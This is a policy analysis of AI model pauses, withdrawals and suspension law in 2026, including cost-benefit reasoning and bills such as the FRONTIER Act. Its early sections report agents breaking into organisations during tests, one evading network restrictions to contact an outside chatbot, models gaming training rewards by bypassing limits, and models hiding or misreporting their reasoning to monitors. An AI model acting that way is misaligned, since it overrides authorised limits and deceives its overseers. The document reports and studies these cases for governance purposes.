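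Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September, as Business Today and 9to5Google reported. A limited launch by itself is weak evidence of a safety concern, because companies also limit access when they are short of computing power.

### Pauses after models broke out of their tests

Several stops in August and September came after OpenAI and Anthropic found that their own agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, had gone beyond what the companies permitted. These stops were not responses to customers misusing a model.

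| Developer | Trigger | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some late training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
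| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The public release planned for October | No later release publicly known |

The trigger listed in the table for the September pause comes from a Press Trust of India account of OpenAI's report. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI had probably resumed at least some of the work by 1 December, when UK AISI published its tests of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

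The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of doing a task and receives rewards for good results. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes how more capable models get better at gaming these rewards, and may bypass a restriction if that raises their score. They can do this during training, before customers have access to the model.

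GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear-cut case because OpenAI stopped a public release over the model's own conduct. If a company asks such a model to test one server and the model also attacks a supplier's server, a classifier that looks for malicious requests may not help, because the company's request was legitimate.

### Anthropic's three delays in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November confirms that the six-week delay applies only to pretraining, and gives a separate reason for each of Anthropic's three decisions. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage about training, and Johnson quotes the passage about releases and internal use:

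| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until they improve, with no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better protection for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend | At least six weeks, from November to January |

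Only the first decision directly concerns customers who misuse a model. The second mainly guards against unauthorised action inside the company. The third deals partly with theft of the weights.

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor credible suspicion of one had caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. In the meantime, it moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, according to Scripps News. It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

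TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, in which case the "delay" would barely affect its plans.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors before the essay appeared, which is the best evidence that the delay was real. According to TechTrenches, the company's share prospectus of 26 October listed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining among the risks to the business. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The earlier disclosure also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay to publicize the essay, though the company still chose when to present it as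 an act of responsibility.

The delay's effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses that autumn, and Anthropic had recent models to sell, having released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but this is little evidence of the delay's effect because index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

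### Employees who oppose releasing the newest models

On 24 November, six days before the essay, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

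The headline, which called the models too powerful "to ever release", is therefore stronger than the evidence. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they don't show how many employees hold this view. The sources also gave no test results that outsiders could examine. The companies' conduct makes the general concern more credible, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was about to disclose its pause in releases. Neither decision was permanent by its stated terms.

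The employees mostly feared losing control of the models. They described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. If that is accurate, withholding a release would not be enough. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict their models to internal use. Some people proposed that developers keep their best models to themselves and sell what the models produce, such as scientific results. Customers would still benefit, but outsiders would have fewer chances to test the models, and the companies would gain an advantage that nobody else could buy.

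### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

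Anthropic reasons that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough odds. In his example, fast development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60% if a rival does. If the rival will go ahead regardless, Anthropic makes a bad outcome more likely by stopping alone. The argument holds if the numbers are right, but any developer can claim the 80% for itself. If they all do, none will stop, although everyone might be safer if they stopped together.

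Even the old promise would probably not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, because the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The company restricted the model less than two months after weakening the promise, and delayed pretraining nine months after the change. A written pledge is thus a poor guide to whether a company will delay or restrict its models, and is useful mainly because outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

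OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about cyber risk. In the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This helps explain why OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August, before it was certain the model had reached Critical.

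But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the company announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI has since adopted further safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some of these promises have legal force in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises this as submitting one document for the law and keeping another "for real". Anthropic may therefore face no legal consequences for changing a commitment that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

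### How far voluntary restraint can be trusted

A developer can act earlier than anyone else because it sees the first test results. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos in February, when few people outside the company knew the model existed. By contrast, the US government restricted Fable 5 only after its public release. A developer can also choose a narrower measure, such as blocking one function or delaying one training run, and can keep a model available to allied governments and foreign staff, both of which the June export order cut off. Developers can also halt training by their own American staff, which export controls don't cover.

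Amodei argues that restraint spreads through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a responsible practice leads someone to join Anthropic, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and he says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

The clearest recent test of his theory gave a mixed result. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators, including the research organisation METR. However, thezvi writes that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

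Developers have less reason to delay a model when a rival is about to release a similar one. Waiting would lose them more customers and prevent less harm, since attackers will soon have the rival's model. Both Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's framework allow for this, so their promises are weakest when several companies have dangerous models at once. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, and they may tolerate one short delay more easily than a series of them.

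Restraint can be good marketing too. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and thinks it led the press to accept too easily that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But Anthropic gave up several months of sales to the general public, which suggests that publicity wasn't its only motive. The November delay is less convincing evidence of restraint because outsiders can't tell how much it cost.

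The more serious weakness is that the developer decides when its own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic went from having inadequate safeguards to releasing Fable 5 in 18 days, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after stopping work on it. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders could judge them better if the companies had announced in advance which test results would allow a release, as UK AISI did when it built a fixed challenge for the models to pass or fail. Anthropic could still publish such a test for the training delay that ends in January, and let METR confirm the result and the date training starts.

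## The argument for temporary suspension and the objections to it

Whether a government orders a model offline or its developer withholds it, the decision needs the same justification. For a model that could help attackers, the full argument has six premises:

1. The model gives attackers abilities that they cannot get elsewhere.
2. Nobody can rely on its safeguards for now.
3. The likely harm is grave and hard to reverse.
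4. A suspension would prevent much of that harm.
5. Someone will use the time gained to fix something.
6. No milder measure would do, and the suspension costs less than the harm it avoids.

David Sacks briefly made the case for suspension in June, in remarks quoted in the blog post *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was "Mythos with guardrails", he wrote, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues more cautiously that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that leads governments to intervene with other technologies. Both arguments start from Anthropic's own view of Mythos's dangers but leave out rival models, attackers' other tools and what defenders would lose from a suspension.

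### What attackers could get elsewhere

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline, and absolute risk as the total risk. For a suspension, the useful baseline is a world in which the model is offline but attackers still have everything else.

The most common objection in June was that rival models could do the same things. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, signed by security experts, called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Nolan reports that an administration official disagreed, telling Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. The published tests mostly support the letter. Weaker models reproduced Amazon's results, and GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on UK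 AISI's simulated company network. The best public evidence for the official's view is that a newer Mythos Preview finished an industrial network that every earlier model had failed to finish.

A model can add to the risk of misuse even when an equally capable rival is available. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk is the same with or without the model only if attackers know about the rival, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker might use one model to find software flaws and another, which refuses less often, to write the exploits.

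Comparing each model only with its latest rivals can also hide growth in the total risk. Suppose ten successive models each raise the expected damage from cyberattacks by 10%. No single release looks alarming, but the expected damage ends up about 2.6 times as high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, from a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the same concern but still describes marginal risk as important for keeping measures proportionate.

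Officials can use the post-AI baseline to judge whether suspending one model would help, and the pre-AI baseline to judge whether the combined risk from all models has become unacceptable. An unacceptable combined risk might justify restricting several models at once.

### Whether the safeguards have failed

Since every frontier model has some jailbreak, a suspension needs evidence of a more serious failure. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and didn't think the safeguards had failed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers asked the model to fix code, then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders do this every day, and she argues that a model unable to help with it would be worse at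 fixing bugs.

A script that proves a repair works can also show an attacker how to exploit computers that don't have the repair. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 tests, measures how much more effort someone would need to turn a model's answer into a harmful capability, which is a better measure than the wording of the request. A test script for a known flaw leaves an attacker with a lot of work, while a chain of exploits that escapes a browser's sandbox leaves very little. The case for suspension is strongest when a jailbreak produces answers that leave little work and the developer can't fix the jailbreak within days.

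### How grave and lasting the harm would be

The AI-assisted attacks known so far have mostly stolen data or taken services offline for a few days. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concluded that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target on their own. UK AISI's December results weaken that conclusion, but the simulated network it used had no security team to respond.

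Supporters of suspension can reply that rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm. A 1% chance of an attack costing $20 billion adds $200 million to the expected cost, twice as much as a hundred certain attacks costing $1 million each. Some of the damage is also permanent, since a ministry that restores its website still can't recall stolen documents. Officials should therefore identify the systems they fear for and the damage that would outlast an attack, because "cyber risk" covers everything from a defaced web page to a failed power grid.

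### How many attackers would lose access

Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to an effective suspension. Most of the attackers whose servers investigators examined this autumn were running models that no American order could withdraw. Moussouris argues that controls on Fable 5 did nothing to slow such attackers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she accepts that the shutdown inconvenienced Chinese developers who were copying the model's abilities through distillation, but adds that they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models.

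Smaller models are not perfect substitutes. An expert could divide a large program into pieces and have a small model check each one, as experts told Nolan, but a novice would struggle to build such a system. A suspension therefore probably stops more novices than experts, which is useful, but less so than officials might hope.

Another objection is that a suspension may not stop spies who have stolen access. A spy with an American customer's account could get around a ban on foreign users but not a shutdown for everyone, and neither would stop a spy who had copied the weights. If the China-linked group that officials suspected of using Mythos had a stolen account, Anthropic's worldwide shutdown gave more protection than the government's order required. But it was unclear how the group had gained access, according to Albergotti.

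### What anyone would do with the time

A suspension only postpones the danger unless someone makes repairs in the meantime. Three weeks is long enough to develop a new classifier but far too short to secure most of the world's software. By September, maintainers had fixed only about 9% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Moussouris considers even June's new classifier harmful, because Fable 5 now sends more routine debugging to a weaker model and few of the organisations that most need help will ever qualify for Mythos. Her objection shows why officials should specify the repair they want before the suspension begins. If the only available repair removes an ability that defenders need, defenders may be better off without the repair.

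### Milder measures and the loss to defenders

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) treat emergency shutdown as one of several measures a developer can take after releasing a model. They want developers to prepare these measures in advance, monitor their models and plan for recovery. A developer could, for example, block one function, limit how many cybersecurity questions a user can ask, or require proof of identity from users working on exploits.

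It could also limit the model to vetted defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access", meaning that a developer shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The US government did this when it restored Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, and it could probably have started with such a list on 12 June. Officials had a harder choice with Fable 5, which was open to the public.

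Defenders' strongest complaint was that they have to follow rules that attackers ignore. Edgard Capdevielle, who heads the security company Nozomi Networks, made this point in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The same article quotes Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur, who thought the open letter contradicted itself because, if Fable 5 was not uniquely good, defenders could use another model and lose little. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order, but in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse* he accused many of the signatories of having been paid to argue the opposite nine weeks earlier.

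Korman's criticism is fair, but the signatories' two claims can both be true if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. A criminal can try another model the same day, while a bank may need weeks of legal and privacy checks before switching. In June, the partners who had already built Mythos into their work probably lost more than Fable 5's new users did.

Moussouris also cites a warning from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies therefore shipped browsers with weak encryption, which made data easier to steal. Those controls shaped software for years, so they are a better argument against a lasting restriction than against a three-week suspension.

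### A formula with invented numbers

The costs and benefits fit into a simple formula:

Net benefit = (H × s) − U − D

H is the expected harm attackers would do with the model during the suspension, and s is the share of that harm they could not do with other tools. U is the loss to ordinary users. D is the harm from attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model.

Suppose that, if attackers had no other tools, a 30-day suspension would remove a 1% chance of a $20 billion attack, an expected loss of $200 million, and prevent another $100 million in losses from smaller attacks. H is then $300 million. In the first two rows of the table below, users and defenders each lose $60 million. All the numbers are invented, and the table is in millions of dollars.

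| Who has good substitutes? | s | Harm avoided | Users' loss | Defenders' loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 80% | 240 | 60 | 60 | +120 |
| Only attackers | 10% | 30 | 60 | 60 | −90 |
| Attackers and defenders | 10% | 30 | 60 | 10 | −40 |
| Everyone | 10% | 30 | 10 | 10 | +10 |

Only s changes between the first two rows, and that change turns a large benefit into a large loss. With these costs, the suspension breaks even when s is 40%, since 40% of $300 million equals the $120 million lost.

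The last row is less obvious. If everyone can switch easily, the suspension prevents little harm but also causes little disruption. Good rival models therefore weaken the case for a suspension most when attackers can switch to them and other users can't. Ordinary users may have trouble switching because a rival that matches the suspended model at hacking may be worse at the tasks they need.

The estimated probability of a disaster matters just as much. If it is 0.2% instead of 1%, H falls to $140 million, and even the first row becomes a loss of $8 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, from past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimating how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025)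 applies such a method to nine kinds of attack and describes the results as useful mainly for comparing and ranking risks. The formula is likewise more useful for showing which assumption decides the answer than for calculating a reliable dollar amount.

The argument for suspension also omits harms that outlast the suspension itself. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, feared it would set a precedent that American models can't do defensive research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. That would be a serious loss, because officials rely on developers for early warnings.

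### When a suspension should end

An estimate for 30 days can't justify an indefinite suspension. Rivals and open models catch up, so s usually falls with time, while the losses to users and defenders accumulate. Lutnick's order nevertheless applied "until further notice". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the suspension once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, but he didn't say what test the patch had to pass.

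*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes several ways to argue that a system is safe, and three could be used to end a suspension:

- A comparative argument would show that the model, even when jailbroken, helps attackers no more than the tools they already have.
- A threshold argument would show that the remaining risk is below a level somebody has set in advance.
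- A guideline argument would show that the developer has followed a recognised safety framework.

The comparative argument is the most relevant because it directly addresses the purpose of the suspension. If officials accepted it, they would also have to lift a suspension when a rival caught up, even if nobody had fixed anything. The guideline argument is the weakest, since a developer can follow every procedure and still have a classifier that fails.

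A threshold needs to be a number, as it is in the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Governments have no comparable figure for cyberattacks, but they could set one for how reliably a repair must block a known jailbreak. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the jailbreak works less than 1% of the time, because one with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers should also try variations, because this result would not rule out a new jailbreak.

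Officials should also set an expiry date, perhaps two weeks after the order, and renew the suspension only if they have new evidence. Otherwise it can become a ban simply because nobody decides to end it.

### Who has to prove what

In the EU, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for products such as medicines and pesticides. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities acting under that principle may instead require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

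A developer can't prove that no jailbreak exists, so it needs a test it could realistically pass. But officials can't rely on the developer's word alone. Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak fits the published evidence, but thezvi warns in *The Once And Future Fable #2* against assuming that the company will be right next time.

The fairest arrangement is to divide the burden of proof. Officials should have to show specific evidence of danger before they suspend a model, though in an emergency this evidence could be incomplete. The developer would then have to show that its repair works, since it controls the repair. To extend the suspension beyond its expiry date, officials would have to prove that the danger remained. Each side would have to produce the evidence it can most easily get, and neither could win just by waiting.

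### Precaution and proportionality

Precaution allows a government to act before anyone has proved a danger, but proportionality limits how far it may go, so a government can be right to act early and still act too harshly. The two principles are easy to confuse because both come up when officials weigh uncertain risks.

EU law offers a useful way to combine them, although it didn't bind US officials in June. The European Commission wants precautionary measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures, based on the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and open to review as evidence arrives. According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission also considers the acceptable level of risk an entirely political decision. Scientists can inform that decision by estimating what a suspension would prevent.

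In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU's three-part test of proportionality to the testing of AI models. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim with at least some effect; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure works equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. They suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

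The same approach would suit suspensions. Officials could begin by blocking the function in question for a few days while testers compare the model with its rivals, and order a full withdrawal only if the tests show a large and lasting danger. If they had evidence of an attack under way, they could order the withdrawal immediately. By this standard, the June order was probably suitable but hard to defend as necessary, at least for the known partners using Mythos 5.

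The precautionary principle also applies to the harm a suspension might do. Officials can't rule out that a defender would have used the model to find a catastrophic flaw the day after it was suspended. If they count only the unlikely disasters that a suspension might prevent, the principle will always favour suspension.

### Two rival models with equal abilities

Suppose two models help attackers equally, attackers can easily switch between them, and no other tool is nearly as useful. Suspending only one model prevents no harm, because attackers will switch to the other, while suspending both prevents all the harm that the models add. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that suspending its own model alone would be pointless, even though attackers need at least one of the two models to do that added harm.

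Williams and colleagues compare this problem to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A government should likewise judge the two models together and restrict both or neither. In *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, flyingpenguin makes the same argument about the June order, saying that a coherent control would cover a capability rather than a company.

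If evidence about one model arrives first, however, officials could suspend that model for a few days while they test the other. To keep only the first model offline for weeks, they would need evidence that its safeguards were weaker or that attackers could not easily switch to the other.

Unequal treatment also changes how developers behave. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the order singled out a company that had imposed unusually strict limits and openly warned about its model. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the order, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Treating comparable models the same way would make such suspicions easier to dispel.

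### A dangerous open-weight model

The *International AI Safety Report* points out that once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall all the copies. The important decision therefore comes before release. Wrongly delaying publication by three months deprives people of three months of use, whereas wrongly publishing lets attackers keep the model for good. This justifies more precaution than with a hosted model.

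The comparison with rival models still matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so developers should compare the model without its safeguards to rival models with theirs in place. An open model that looks no more capable than GPT-5.5 could still give attackers much more help, because nobody can block their requests.

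Once a model's weights are public, a government can ask websites to remove them and warn likely victims, but it can't effectively suspend the model. It should then consider giving defenders more access to the best closed models, because attackers already have a strong tool. A dangerous open model weakens the case for suspending a closed one of similar ability, even though it increases the total danger.

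### A withdrawal that interrupts urgent repairs

A company making hospital software might be repairing 40 serious flaws with the help of a hosted model, at a rate of two a day. If an order takes the model offline for 14 days and halves the company's pace, it will repair 14 flaws in that time instead of 28. The delay may do no harm if attackers don't know about the remaining flaws, but if they are already exploiting one of them, the suspension could cause the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

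An exemption for named defenders would solve most of this problem, and officials could include it in the order from the start. An exempt company might have to keep the model on a closed network, limit it to a few employees and let the developer monitor its use. The model could still be stolen, but the risk would be much lower than with public access.

The exemption is harder to defend if the model is suspended because it breaks into systems without permission. The hospital company's own use could then cause the harm, even if its staff are honest. The company should finish the repairs with a weaker model unless it can keep the stronger one in a sealed environment, away from any hospital's live network.

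## Who should have the power to suspend a model

An expiry date or an exemption for defenders only protects people if whoever suspends a model has to follow it. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, no American law set such terms for AI models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argued that developers could now lose their main products under criteria the public had never seen. The think tank wanted the administration to publish a process immediately, but thought only Congress could create one that would also bind the next administration. Congress had not done so by early December. The EU has the power to withdraw models but is not publicly known to have used it. The American proposals differ most over whether a judge should rule before or after a model goes offline.

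### Informal vetoes and voluntary tests in Washington

The White House was influencing Anthropic's decisions before it had a written procedure for doing so. According to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and the White House refused. It is unclear whether the government had the legal power to block this, but Anthropic complied. The policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. The veto didn't last long, since Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing.

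President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

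The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials and developers three tasks:

- The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of cyber skills, which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
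- The developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to require licences for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House described oversight of models as "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation.

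A standard clause at the end of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department was free to use export controls ten days later. Under another such clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer can therefore give officials 30 days of access, fix everything they find, and still have no legal protection if the government restricts the model the day after its release.

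The White House accord of 29 September is even weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it, and it gives no official the power to stop a model. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

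### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

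The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. It is not publicly known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

The Act sets a clearer condition for mild measures than for severe ones. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate, and the article sets no time limit. The general EU principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, but a provider can't tell from the Act what test result would get its model withdrawn.

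### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill, which Trahan's office published, borrows California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

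The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers more kinds of cyberattack than California's law does. It includes attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. It also includes a model's help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available, so attacks by people who misuse a model would count. However, the bill is unclear about whether help counts as publicly available when rival models also give it. The bill excludes information that people can get from public sources "other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot's answer would not trigger this exclusion. A developer could still argue that help from rival models is "publicly available", and Anthropic made much the same argument in June.

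A suspension would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, if it has not already expired.
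3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must state what would end it. The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate one could lead to up to ten years in prison.

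These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June, but court review would come late. Until a final order, judges could hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems no court could decide whether the provisional order had been arbitrary. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the first review would take place inside the department that issued the order.

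The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It may not prevent another order like June's, because a future Secretary could give a different reason, as Lutnick did when he wrote in his letter that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the science committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte.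 The original would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while the new version would override only less stringent ones. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's later plan

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. Under the bill, the government would need a judge's approval to block a model's release or use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill's casualty and damage figures are about the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

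Under the draft bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other department or official could suspend it. It is unclear whether the draft would also stop the Commerce Department from sending another export letter.

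No member of Congress is publicly known to have introduced the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Six weeks later, in his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for more government power than the draft would give. He wants mandatory tests, run by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a rule letting the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept pace. A model could reach those limits long before anyone could show that a catastrophe was imminent.

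Johnson reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers pauses because they reward companies for building safer technology. He suggested that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would need far more money and staff.

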